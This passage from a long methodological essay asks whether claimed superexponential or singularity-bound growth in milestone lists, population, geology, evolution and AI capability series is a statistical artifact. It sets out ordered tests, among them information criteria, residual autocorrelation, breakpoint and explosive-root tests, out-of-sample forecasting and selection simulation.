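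Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, provides a real version of the end-date test with a second list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He drew them from Sagan's and Boyer's lists, an older list he had made with a colleague, 25 suggestions from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and a few from other scientists. His first list ended in 1995, and its curve peaked in 1990. The new list ends in 2023, and its peak falls three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, at about 2016. He finds the new results largely compatible with the old ones, because the curve has the same width and the Internet is still near the top. But the peak moved with the end of the list, as one would expect of an artifact. Modis (2026) still argues that transformative change may soon begin to slow.

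Modis himself raised the objection that people remember fewer events the further back they look. "This by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones," he wrote. A friend had told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years.

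He answered in 2025 that the greatest milestones are not forgotten, and that his fit depends mostly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too recent for milestones to have been forgotten. He also thinks it unlikely that we have overlooked a great milestone of recent decades, since people recognized the Internet and AI at once. This addresses forgetting, but recent events can also seem more important than they will later. His list has nothing between printing and the steam engine, a period of more than 300 years that includes Newton and the telescope, though someone making such a list in 1750 would surely have included both.

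### Agreement among lists

The best reply to these objections is that many different lists show similar acceleration. Kurzweil used fifteen lists for this reason, and Korotayev's comparison of Modis's and Panov's lists makes the point more strongly. Those two lists share only one milestone with roughly the same name and date, and they hardly match at all for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet the same equation fits both.

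This rules out copying but not a shared habit. If every compiler picks a similar number of events for each factor of ten in age, lists from unrelated sources will all produce hyperbolas with similar constants. They will also have similar singularity dates if their authors worked at about the same time, as Modis and Panov did. The disagreement about events makes an artifact more likely, because independent experts should mostly have named the same events if the curve described real turning points in the history of life. A curve that stays much the same when most of the events change probably comes from how the compilers spaced them.

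Korotayev was also impressed that von Foerster's population curve becomes infinite in 2027, almost the same year as the milestone curve. The coincidence is less striking given that fits to population alone produce dates from 1980 to 2052. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that world population grew by about the same factor, 2.5 to 2.8, between each milestone and the next, and that the waits between milestones shrank by that factor too. But this follows from the two fits. If population is inversely proportional to the time left until 2027, and each milestone cuts the time left by a factor of 2.67, population must grow 2.67-fold between milestones.

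Population growth could still have caused some real acceleration in the number of important events. The blogger who wrote about selection had earlier proposed that breakthroughs come at a steady rate of two per century for every billion people. That would explain why breakthroughs are more frequent now, without any singularity in technology itself, but it cannot explain the crowding among events before humans existed. The blogger guessed that population accounts for most of the pattern in recorded history, but doubted that the lists were good enough to test this.

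### Choosing events by a physical criterion

Another reply is to choose events by a physical criterion instead of by reputation. Richard Coren treated evolution as a matter of how information is passed on, and selected 13 "critical transitions" in it. When Modis fitted an S-curve to them, its growth rate peaked around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with his own estimate of 1990, but conceded that it must be partly luck. The 130-year difference is small on a scale of billions of years but much too large for a forecast about this century.

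A criterion helps only if the compiler applies it equally strictly to the whole timeline. Panov's list for the history of life uses boundaries that geologists have drawn from fossils, but its threshold drops as it approaches the present. The first three boundaries, the beginnings of the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic, separate eras, while the next two, the beginnings of the Neogene and Quaternary, separate periods, which are subdivisions of eras. If Panov had used periods throughout, the entries would not have sped up for most of the last 540 million years. From the Cambrian to the Paleogene, periods lasted between about 25 and 80 million years, and the later ones were not systematically shorter. When Modis looked at the fossil record in detail, he similarly described major events over nearly 800 million years, including the Cambrian explosion and the death of the dinosaurs, as coming at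 a roughly constant rate.

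## Growth rates measured over unequal intervals

In the population and output series, as in the milestone lists, old observations are far apart and recent ones are close together, even though nobody picked the series' dates for their importance the way compilers pick milestones. In Kremer's population series, the first gap is 700,000 years and the last is ten. A growth rate averaged over a long gap blends booms with collapses, while a short gap can fall entirely within a boom. Measured growth can therefore seem to rise toward the present even if long-run growth never changed.

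### A population that booms and collapses

Suppose a population grows 0.2% a year for 300 years, then loses a third of its people to a plague, and repeats this cycle forever. Each period of growth multiplies the population by 1.82. After the plague, the population is 1.21 times as large as when the cycle began, so its average growth rate over the cycle is 0.065% a year.

| Length of window | Windows with no collapse | Growth per year without a collapse | Growth per year with collapses | Average over all windows |
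|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5 in 6 | 0.2% | −0.61% | 0.065% |
| 150 years | 1 in 2 | 0.2% | −0.07% | 0.065% |
| 300 years | none | – | 0.065% | 0.065% |
| 3,000 years | none | – | 0.065% | 0.065% |

An analyst has two population estimates 3,000 years apart and a third from 50 years after that. Measured growth is 0.065% a year over the long gap and will probably be 0.2% over the short one, so growth appears to have tripled. The population also grew sevenfold during the long gap, so fitting the growth equation to these figures gives a scale exponent B of about 0.58 and a singularity about 860 years away.

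The last column of the table shows that short windows are unbiased on average, because the rare ones that contain a collapse offset the rest. An analyst with 50-year figures for all of history would see no trend. The false acceleration comes from comparing long past windows with a short recent one that happens to miss a collapse.

### Sediment that arrives in bursts

Geologists estimate how fast sediment builds up by dividing the thickness of a layer by the time it took to form. Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such rates in a 1981 paper and found that they spanned at least 11 orders of magnitude. Rates averaged over longer time spans were lower, a pattern geologists now call the Sadler effect. Measurement error and the compaction of old layers contributed to it, but Sadler attributed most of it to sediment arriving in bursts with pauses between them.

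Schumer and Jerolmack (2009), in *Real and apparent changes in sediment deposition rates through time*, use a river delta as an example. Most of the sediment arrives in yearly floods. After centuries or millennia the river changes course, and the old channel may get no sediment for thousands of years. A geologist who measures a few decades of mud in an active channel gets a higher rate than one who measures a million years of rock, because the longer interval includes all the pauses.

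They also worked out how the length of the pauses determines the size of the effect. Suppose the chance that a pause lasts longer than t falls as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. Such pauses have no finite average length, because the longer one looks, the longer the longest pause tends to be. The measured rate over an interval t is then proportional to

t^(γ−1)

If γ is 0.5, measuring over an interval 100 times as long gives a tenth of the rate. On a log-log graph, the rates fall along a line with a slope of γ − 1, or −0.5 here. Over intervals of less than a century, the slope is about −0.5 for floodplains and −0.8 for river channels. When Schumer and Jerolmack simulated pauses that did have a finite average, the measured rate soon settled at a constant value.

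The Sadler effect casts doubt on the claim that a more variable climate sped up the erosion of mountains in the last 5 million years. Some geologists drew that conclusion because sediment seems to have built up 2 to 10 times as fast in that period as before. Schumer and Jerolmack compared rates for the Eastern Alps with rates for carbonate platforms, which are limestone deposits that do not depend on eroding mountains. Over similar time spans, the slope was −0.28 for the Alps and −0.23 for the limestone. They concluded that nobody could prove the Sadler effect explained the whole rise, but that treating the rise as real was equally problematic. The blog post *Using sedimentation rates to infer long term global climate change* (Clastic Detritus, 2010) shows four series of this kind that all turn up sharply near the present, and describes the upturn as an artifact.

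One of the ocean records in this dispute comes in equal steps of 5 million years, but its older steps still contain rates measured over longer intervals. The researchers had calculated the rates from thousands of unevenly spaced dates before sorting them into equal steps.

### Evolution that looks fastest up close

Biologists found the same pattern in evolution. In 1983 the paleontologist Philip Gingerich collected rates of change in animals' bodies from laboratories, field studies and fossils, over intervals whose lengths spanned seven orders of magnitude. The shortest intervals gave the highest rates. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues reported in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (2021) that rates of DNA change and species formation are also higher when measured over shorter intervals.

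Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, interpreted the slope of a log-log graph of evolutionary rate against the length of the interval. A trait that moves steadily in one direction has the same rate over any interval, so the slope is 0. If it only moves back and forth, the total change is about the same after 10 generations as after 1,000, and the slope is −1. Random steps give a slope of about −0.5. He checked this with an experiment in which a geneticist bred mice for 23 generations. The slope was −0.24 for mice bred to be large, −0.15 for mice bred to be small, and −0.84 for mice bred without selection.

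De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalyzed six datasets:

| What changed | Records | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Body size of vertebrates | 5,392 | −1.02 |
| Sexually selected traits, over 3 to 26 generations | 23 | −1.31 |
| Number of species in an order | 434 | −1.04 |
| Bodies within a single generation, mostly of harvested fish | 302 | −0.83 |
| Number of species, from dated evolutionary trees | 114 | −0.53 |
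| Diversity of fossil groups | 90 | −0.24 |

In the first four rows, the slope is at or close to −1, so the amount of change has little to do with how much time passed. The fish are a useful check because the usual pattern appears even though evolution cannot accumulate within one generation. The last two rows do show change building up over time. Even the shallow fossil slope may be an artifact, though. *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* (Reijenga and Close, 2025) reports that the trend disappears from fossil data after controlling for biased sampling.

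De Lisle and Svensson also report that the spread of time intervals alone explains 99.5% of the differences among the six datasets in how rate and time vary together. Without the body-size data, that figure falls to 39%, which is a weak result from five datasets.

### Noise divided by time

Measurement error can produce the pattern without any booms or pauses. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, split a measured rate into two parts:

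measured rate = (true change / time) + (error / time)

A measured rate of change is the true rate plus the measurement error divided by the interval. The error in measuring a bone is as large for bones a century apart as for bones a million years apart, so even if the true rate is constant, the error term shrinks as the interval grows. Plotted against interval length, that term is a hyperbola.

They fitted this model to five datasets, then shuffled each one, so that a change measured over one interval was divided by the length of another. For example, shuffling can divide the change in water fleas over a summer by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 rates of change in body size, the model explained 86.9% of the variation in rates when fitted to the real data and 85.6% on average when fitted to shuffled data. The model did substantially worse on shuffled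 DNA data, so the link between change and time carries some information in that dataset.

The shuffling test shows that the pattern does not require any link between change and time, but not that the changes are measurement errors. A body size that evolution keeps within narrow limits would also change by similar amounts over short and long intervals. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of how natural selection varies, favors this explanation. In the body-size data, rates measured over the same interval typically differ by 59% of their average, and O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of this variation is real and how much is error.

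Either way, combining such rates with dates can produce a false singularity. In Sadler's data, the measurement interval was almost proportional to the sample's age, so a rate inversely proportional to the interval is almost inversely proportional to age. As with the milestone lists, the result is a hyperbola with its singularity at the present.

Harmon and colleagues rejected the possibility that evolution is really speeding up, for two reasons. They saw no reason why it should speed up everywhere at once and over such long periods. Fossils alone also show the same pattern, with high rates over short intervals even when those intervals are far from the present.

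### Human tools and human numbers

The closest comparison to the economic series comes from archaeology. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artifacts such as arrowheads, pots and houses. The slope of log rate against log interval was −0.60. On his fitted line, a typical dimension changes 2.2% when measured over one year, but only 42% over 1,000 years, or 0.035% a year. The same kinds of objects appear to change 63 times as fast over the shorter interval. Archaeologists can date recent objects more closely, so they can measure recent changes over shorter intervals. Perreault concluded that the interval effect explains at least part of why technology seems to have changed faster in recent periods.

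Biologists and archaeologists usually ignore the direction of change, so a shrinking arrowhead counts the same as a growing one, and noise mostly adds to the rate. Economists keep the sign when they measure growth in population and output. As with the year-1 figure, an estimate that is too high makes earlier growth look too fast and later growth too slow, and the errors roughly cancel.

These errors cancel only on average, though. If each population estimate is typically off by 10%, the error in measured growth between two of them is about 14%. Over 1,000 years that adds or subtracts about 0.014% a year, but over 50 years it adds or subtracts about 0.28% a year, more than the entire boom in the made-up population.

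How much the interval effect matters depends on the method:

- Plotting growth rates against their dates is the most exposed. Kremer's first gap shows population rising from 125,000 to 1 million, or about 0.0003% a year. At 0.2% a year, a population would do that in about 1,040 years, so the gap has room for hundreds of booms and collapses.
- Kremer's regression of growth on population is less exposed. It keeps the sign and gives long intervals more weight. But most of the short intervals come from the last two centuries, when world population did not collapse. They all describe one boom, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence overstates how much is known.
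- Curves fitted to the level of population, such as von Foerster's, avoid the problem because nobody divides by the length of a gap.
- Roodman's diffusion also allows for the length of each gap. But its shocks are independent, so a boom never makes a collapse more likely, and his estimate of B still depended on whether he used yearly or ten-yearly modern data.

The most direct remedy is to measure growth over equal intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used rolling 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at the present. Reassuringly, Kremer's slope did not shrink when he kept only evenly spaced data. But some of his early figures are guesses made by projecting growth backward, so his evenly spaced data, like the ocean sediment record, may not contain evenly spaced measurements.

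De Lisle and Svensson recommend the simpler check of comparing the amount of change instead of the rate. A slope of −1 means a short interval contains as much total change as a long one. If a short interval contains clearly more, the interval effect alone is unlikely to explain it.

### What survives equal intervals

The evidence for acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500 is weak by this check. On Kremer's figures, annual growth was about 1.6 times as fast between the year 1 and 1500 as in the previous 10,000 years, but a slope of only −0.26 would produce that difference with no real acceleration. Over periods this long, such a slope would require rare disasters so large that a longer period usually contains a worse one, rather than regular collapses like those in the made-up population. Nobody knows whether disasters in ancient populations followed that pattern.

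The start of farming is better evidence of acceleration. Population grew 42-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, compared with 8-fold over the first 700,000 years of Kremer's series. The early population estimates would have to be very wrong for the earlier growth rate to have been higher.

The rise after 1500 is the clearest case. Population grew about 5.9-fold between 1500 and 1950, more than twice the growth of the previous 1,500 years in less than a third of the time. Dividing those 450 years into equal windows removes the interval effect altogether:

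| Window | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1650 | 425 to 545 | 0.17% |
| 1650 to 1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.33% |
| 1800 to 1950 | 900 to 2,516 | 0.69% |

The growth rate roughly doubled from each window to the next. If the 1800 figure were 20% too high or too low, the rate would still rise at each step, and growth in the last window would be between 0.56% and 0.83% a year. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so the last window did not stop just before a collapse.

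## Tests to run before claiming superexponential growth

A curve can bend upward because of a selection rule, unequal intervals, the units or a lucky run, and no single test detects all of these. The tests work best in a fixed order because they depend on one another. Comparing curves is of little use until the analyst has described the noise, and that description is of little use if the analyst picked the data because it bent.

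Series B makes a good trial case. In this made-up curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity in month 70.

### 1. Fix the quantity, the units and the selection rule

Before plotting anything, an analyst should write down the quantity and its units, the selection rule, the start and end dates, the spacing of the observations and the result that will count as acceleration. A p-value assumes a single planned analysis. An analyst with two reasonable choices each for the units, selection rule and spacing, and three for the start date, could run 24 analyses. If growth is exponential, an average of 1.2 of them will show a bend that is significant at the 5% level.

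Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used an explicit selection rule. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. This rule clearly favors successful technologies, and the 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. To test whether their results depended on particular technologies, they repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the 53, and the forecast errors grew with time in much the same way. Units were a harder problem because products such as televisions change over the decades, unlike a kilowatt-hour, and adjusting every series for quality would have taken too much work.

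A fitted exponent can depend on a date chosen when setting up the curve. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, examined the claim that bitcoin's price rises as a fixed power of the time since the currency began in January 2009. The best-fitting power is 5.65 when time is counted from that date and 16.49 when it is counted from 5,000 days earlier. The earlier start fits only a little worse, accounting for 91% of the variation in the log of the price instead of 96%. A hyperbola has the same weakness, because moving the singularity date changes the best-fitting exponent.

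Planning the analysis in advance doesn't work if the analyst has already seen the graph, and people who ask whether growth is accelerating usually have. They can make a genuine advance plan only for data that do not exist yet.

### 2. Describe the noise as well as the curve

Roodman noticed that most of the people who fitted curves to long-run population and output gave no standard errors. His objection goes further than that. Suppose the model is

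y = f(t) + e

where f is some curve and e is an error term that nobody has described. Then every curve fits, because e absorbs whatever f misses. An S-curve fits the history of world population, and so does the outline of a mountain range. The data can count against a curve only after its author has stated how the errors should behave.

The usual null model puts independent errors around a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

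ln y(t) = a + μ·t + e(t)

Here μ is the growth rate, and a lucky year has no effect on the next one. Farmer and Lafond recommend a random walk with drift instead:

ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year starts from the previous year's value, so the shock n(t) shifts every later value. Growth is still exponential on average, but the path drifts away from any fixed line. On their data this model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

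It also yields a formula for how wrong a forecast should be. If an analyst estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from the accumulation of future shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. The factor in front accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks too. With five years of data and a ten-year horizon, the result is 60, so a typical miss is nearly eight times the size of one year's shock. With 16 years of data and the same horizon, the result is about 19, and a typical miss is a little over four times the size of one year's shock.

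Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted but were about twice the predicted size. To match them, they had to assume that 63% of each year's shock repeats the next year.

A random walk with drift can easily be mistaken for curved growth. Suppose the logarithm of a capability measure follows such a walk, and a quadratic is fitted to 14 evenly spaced points assuming independent errors, as most software does. The quadratic coefficient varies about 2.6 times as much as its reported standard error implies. Roughly 40% of such datasets will therefore show statistically significant curvature, instead of the nominal 5%, and half of those will curve upward.

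A random walk is not always the right null model for AI data, because many of the errors come from measurement, and an error in measuring one AI model does not carry over to the next. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike a count of transistors. A realistic null model would combine a random walk with measurement error, but a short series is rarely long enough to separate the two. In that case the analyst can run the later tests twice, once assuming a random walk and once assuming independent measurement errors, and rely on the result less favorable to superexponential growth.

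### 3. Compare several curves

A hyperbola can fit the data better than an exponential even if the growth rate has jumped only once, so a better fit is weak evidence of superexponential growth. The comparison should include at least an exponential, a quadratic fit to the logarithm, a hyperbola and an exponential with one breakpoint. The quadratic tests for curvature without assuming a singularity.

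A curve with more adjustable constants always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) correct for this by adding a penalty for each constant, and lower scores are better. *A dynamical model of the U.S. mathematics graduate degree pipeline* (2026), which compares 18 versions of one model, uses the standard forms for least-squares fits:

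AIC = 2k + N·ln(SSE/N)

BIC = k·ln N + N·ln(SSE/N)

N is the number of observations, k the number of constants and SSE the sum of squared errors. The BIC penalty is larger from eight observations up, as *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) notes, because ln 8 is just over 2. In small samples AIC is too lenient, and the usual correction is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1)

To beat the exponential with 14 observations, each curve's squared error must be lower than the exponential's by the amount shown in the table. The count of constants includes the size of the noise.

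| Curve for ln y | Constants | Cut needed, AIC | Cut needed, BIC | Cut needed, AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: a + b·t | 3 | – | – | – |
| Quadratic: a + b·t + c·t² | 4 | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| Hyperbola: a − (1/B)·ln(t_c − t) | 4 | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| One breakpoint: slope changes once | 5 | 25% | 31% | 48% |

With so few points, the choice of criterion can decide the winner. An analyst who reports only AIC has picked the easiest hurdle.

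Even a large dataset may show that a trend curves without showing which curve it follows. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) fits a straight line and two curves to 672 months of temperature records. In all five datasets, even the weaker curve beats the line by 30 to 84 BIC points. The gap between the two curves is only a fifth to a third as large as the gap between either one and the line. For growth data, a near-tie between the quadratic and the hyperbola would mean that the growth rate has risen, but that the singularity date comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

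All of these scores assume independent errors and can be badly misleading when errors are correlated. Baquero and Menezes found that three overlapping S-curves beat a power law for bitcoin's price by 2,547 points of AIC. When they repeated the comparison on artificial prices generated from a true power law with persistent noise, the S-curves still beat the power law, by 4,552 points.

A dataset can also contain fewer independent observations than data points. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) ranks growth laws on twelve points, and its most flexible law beats the exponential by 90 AICc units. But the intermediate points all follow the shape of one Morgan Stanley scenario and, as the paper acknowledges, are not independent observations, so the ranking mostly measures how well each formula can fit the bank's curve.

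### 4. Look for runs in the residuals

If a curve has the right shape and the noise is independent, a positive residual should follow a negative one about as often as it follows a positive one. The lag-one autocorrelation measures any departure from this:

r = Σ e(t)·e(t−1) / Σ e(t)²

The lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals is near zero for independent errors and near 1 for errors that change slowly. The Ljung–Box test, one of five residual checks that Baquero and Menezes ran, covers several lags together.

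For estimating an average, N observations with autocorrelation r provide about as much information as N·(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. If the monthly temperature residuals had an autocorrelation of 0.6, the 672 months would be equivalent to 168 independent ones. The data would still favor acceleration, but the BIC margins would fall from 30–84 to roughly 4–18. Fourteen AI models with an autocorrelation of 0.5 would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

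The check is also weakest on short series. With 14 points, r has a standard error of about 0.27 when its true value is zero, so only values beyond about ±0.5 stand out from noise. Roodman's preferred GWP fit, for example, passes a test for evenly spread errors, but his fits with more points, using yearly data after 1950, fail it.

Either persistent noise or a curve of the wrong shape can cause runs in the residuals. To separate the two, the analyst can include persistent noise in the model for every candidate curve and compare the fits again. If the hyperbola no longer fits better than the other curves, the data are not enough to tell acceleration from drift.

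### 5. Regress growth on level

Kremer's regression of growth on level tests for a hyperbola without needing a singularity date:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + error

Here y is the level at the start of the interval, and δ is any constant growth or decay.

Measurement errors in the level bias the estimate of B. If one measurement is 5% too high, the next interval starts from too high a level and its measured growth is too low. High levels therefore tend to go with slow growth, which pushes B down. For a quantity that grows exactly 2% a year, measured ten times at five-year intervals with independent errors of 5%, the true B is zero, but the regression will give about −0.36 on average. Using the level at the end of each interval instead would reverse the sign of the bias, because the same error would then move the level and the growth in the same direction.

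One remedy is to use the level from one observation earlier, whose error doesn't affect the growth being explained. The bias is also much smaller when levels span a wide range. Kremer's population figures span a factor of more than 40,000, so modest errors cause little bias.

This regression is nearly useless for closely spaced AI models. In series B, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.75 over the first 30 months. With 14 evenly spaced models, the quantity grows by less than half a doubling between neighbors. If models typically lie half a doubling from the trend, the error in the growth between two neighbors is about 0.7 doublings, more than the growth itself.

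### 6. Raise the bar for a breakpoint found by searching

Testing for a break at a known date is simple. The analyst fits one average growth rate to the whole series, then separate rates before and after the date, and computes

F = (SSE with one rate − SSE with two rates) / (SSE with two rates / (N − 2))

In a large sample with no break, the F statistic for a break at a date chosen in advance exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. But few analysts know the date in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one with the largest F. If they try every date in the middle 70% of a long series, the largest F will exceed 3.84 about 35% of the time even when there is no break.

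The economist Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993. For a change in one coefficient, with that 70% range, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7, so the growth rates must differ by nearly three standard errors instead of two. Hansen's 2012 lecture slides, *Structural Breaks*, give an example from US GDP between 1960 and 2011, where the largest statistic for a model with seven coefficients is 27. The p-value is about 0.03% using ordinary tables and about 1% using Andrews's thresholds, so the break is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the ordinary tables suggest.

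These thresholds are hard to get right. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected his earlier table for tests of eight coefficients. His old 5% threshold gave false alarms 8.4% of the time.

Taking the break date from the news does not stop the data from influencing the choice. Economists who tested for a slowdown after the 1974 oil shock singled out that date because a slowdown had followed, though they thought of it as known in advance. The same problem arises when an analyst dates a break in AI progress to the release of a famous model.

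The test still has three limits. Its thresholds assume that the explanatory variables have stable statistical properties, which rules out a rising time trend, so the analyst should test for a change in the average growth rate rather than in the slope of a line through the levels. A random walk can also look like a broken trend. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish the two among the field's three major advances. The search also skips the first and last 15% of the data, so it cannot find a break in the newest observations, where claims about AI usually place one. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks, but finding several breaks requires even more data.

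### 7. Test for an explosive root

Financial economists look for bubbles with a test that Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed, and it can also detect superexponential growth. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, a review of the method, gives the basic regression as

x(t) = μ + ρ·x(t−1) + recent changes in x + error

If x is the logarithm of a quantity, ρ = 1 gives the random walk with drift. When ρ is above 1, each step adds more to the logarithm than the last, so the growth rate rises. The test statistic is the estimate of ρ minus 1, divided by its standard error, and large positive values count as evidence of explosive growth.

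Using the logarithm is essential because a quantity that grows at a steady 3% a year has a ρ of 1.03 without it, and the test will report ordinary exponential growth as explosive.

Acceleration may affect only part of a series, so the test runs on many windows. One version, the SADF, fixes the start, moves the end forward and keeps the largest statistic. The generalized version, GSADF, moves both:

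GSADF = largest value of the statistic over all start and end dates

The GSADF test varies both the start and the end of the window, which makes it better at finding an explosive episode in the middle of a series. Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend that the shortest window contain a share of the data equal to 0.01 + 1.8/√T, where T is the number of observations. With 14 observations, the shortest window has about 7, and there are 36 windows to try. Seven points are too few to estimate the autoregressive coefficient ρ well, so the test suits long, regular series such as monthly prices.

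A positive result shows only that the growth rate rose within some window, not that the rise continued or that it ends in a singularity. The test also does not identify the cause. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which assesses whether AI stocks are in a bubble, points out that explosive prices may simply reflect explosive fundamentals.

The test also gives false alarms. Skrobotov reports that a one-time change in the drift can make it reject a random walk, so a breakpoint can look like superexponential growth. Shocks with very long memory have the same effect. The standard thresholds assume that drift is small compared with the random movement, which is reasonable for prices but not for a quantity that doubles every few months. For capability data, simulating the null model is a safer way to set the thresholds.

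### 8. Score forecasts on data the model has not seen

The tests so far measure how well a curve describes the data that produced it. To measure prediction, the analyst fits each curve to data before a cutoff, forecasts what came after, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. The Diebold–Mariano test compares two models by taking, at each cutoff, the squared error of one minus the squared error of the other:

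DM = average difference / standard error of that average

The standard error has to allow for overlap, because neighboring cutoffs share most of their data.

Baquero and Menezes ran this test with 11 yearly cutoffs and horizons of up to two years. The three S-curves, which had fitted bitcoin's past best, were among the worst forecasters at long horizons. Repeating the latest price worked best one to three months ahead, and the plain power law worked best from 12 months on. The S-curves had been fitted to particular past waves, and later waves were different. With only 11 cutoffs, the test has modest power, so a tie would not have meant much.

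To test a growth trend, an analyst must withhold the latest data, because extrapolating is much harder than filling a gap between known points. Nguyen and Fithian score their estimates of METR's time horizons by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the data and predicting it from the rest. They do not use release dates in the fitting, and their test checks how well they have measured each AI model, not whether the trend is right.

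Comparing a forecast with later data can reveal a bend that the original fit missed. Suppose an analyst fits an exponential to the first 30 months of series B, using 14 models that each lie about half a doubling from the trend. The forecast for month 42 will be about 1.6 doublings too low, a factor of nearly three. This error is about 2.3 times the forecast's standard error, so a single new model a year later would be good evidence against the exponential.

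Farmer and Lafond found that actual progress at long horizons was slightly slower than their constant-rate forecasts, a hint that most technologies do not speed up. Computing may be an exception, since they cite studies that found superexponential improvement in it over longer periods.

### 9. Move the end date and simulate the selection

The end-date test works on any series that is long enough to estimate a singularity date and wasn't selected with hindsight. Roodman's date does poorly on this test because it moved 16 years later when he added 19 years of data.

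Simulation is more general, because it can include any selection rule that the analyst knows:

1. Fit the null model, including its noise, to the data.
2. Generate at least 1,000 artificial histories, including the items that the real rule would leave out.
3. Apply the real selection rule, observation dates and units to each history.
4. Fit the same curves and record the same statistic, such as the quadratic term or the margin of BIC.
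5. Count how often an artificial history bends at least as much as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Farmer and Lafond used 10,000 artificial datasets to check whether their forecast errors had the predicted distribution. They rejected the model with independent shocks and accepted the one in which 63% of each shock carries over into the next period. If they had simulated only independent shocks, ordinary persistence would have looked like a new effect.

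Even careful simulations can introduce selection. When Roodman tested his method on artificial histories, he discarded those that ended lower than they began because the estimators often failed on them. This was fair, since real history did show growth, but it means the results apply only to histories that did not end below their starting level.

This step fails when nobody can write down the selection rule. An analyst can simulate a rule like "keep every model larger than all earlier ones" but not one like "keep whatever seemed important".

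### How much data it takes to see a bend

Before trusting a negative result, the analyst should ask whether the test could have found the bend. For n evenly spaced observations over a period T, with independent errors of size σ, the standard error of the quadratic term is about

σ·√(180/n) / T²

Doubling the number of observations cuts this by a factor of only 1.4, while doubling the period cuts it by a factor of 4. The table applies the formula to series B, with 14 models in each row and a scatter of half a doubling. The quadratic term is in doublings per month squared, and the last column gives the chance that it will be significant at the 5% level.

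| Months of data | Doublings so far | Quadratic term | Standard error | Ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.3 | 0.0016 | 0.0020 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 36 | 6.9 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 42 | 8.7 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 48 | 11.0 | 0.0026 | 0.0008 | 3.3 | 91% |

The formula assumes many data points. With exactly 14, the standard errors are about an eighth smaller, and the ratios are 0.9 after 30 months and 2.5 after 42 months.

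With 14 models over 30 months, an analyst would probably miss a curve that goes to infinity in another 40 months. Failing to find a bend in such data is therefore almost no evidence for exponential growth. Reaching the conventional 80% chance of detection takes about 46 months of data, only two years before the curve goes to infinity. Reaching it by month 30 would take about 165 models instead of 14.

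With 30 months of data, the true bend is 0.8 standard errors, and an estimate must exceed about 2 standard errors to count as significant. Any upward bend that passes the test is therefore at least 2.4 times too large, and extrapolating from it will tend to put the singularity too early. Errors that accumulate, as in a random walk, would make detection harder still.

### Which test detects which artifact

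| Source of the false bend | Tests that can detect it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones spaced by their distance from the present | End-date test on lists made at earlier dates; simulated selection | Curve comparison; end-date test on one list with entries deleted |
| A rule that keeps only record-setters | Simulated selection | Curve comparison; explosive-root test |
| Long early intervals and short recent ones | Equal intervals; simulation with the real dates | Growth-on-level regression |
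| Units that stretch the top of the scale | Refitting in a second unit chosen in advance | Every test that uses only the original unit |
| Two eras joined together, or a one-time step | Breakpoint test with thresholds for a searched date; comparison that includes a breakpoint | Explosive-root test; hyperbola against exponential alone |
| Noise that persists from one observation to the next | Residual autocorrelation; random-walk null model | AIC and BIC with independent errors |
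| A lucky run at the end | Forecasts of later data | Breakpoint test, which skips the last 15% |
| Errors in the level | Growth regressed on an earlier level | Growth regressed on the level at either end of the interval |

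## Training compute: record-setting runs and joined eras

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers can usually estimate it to within a factor of two or three, and it has grown several hundred million-fold since 2012, so measurement error hardly matters. Yet published doubling times for the years since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, depending on which models the researchers counted and which start and end dates they chose.

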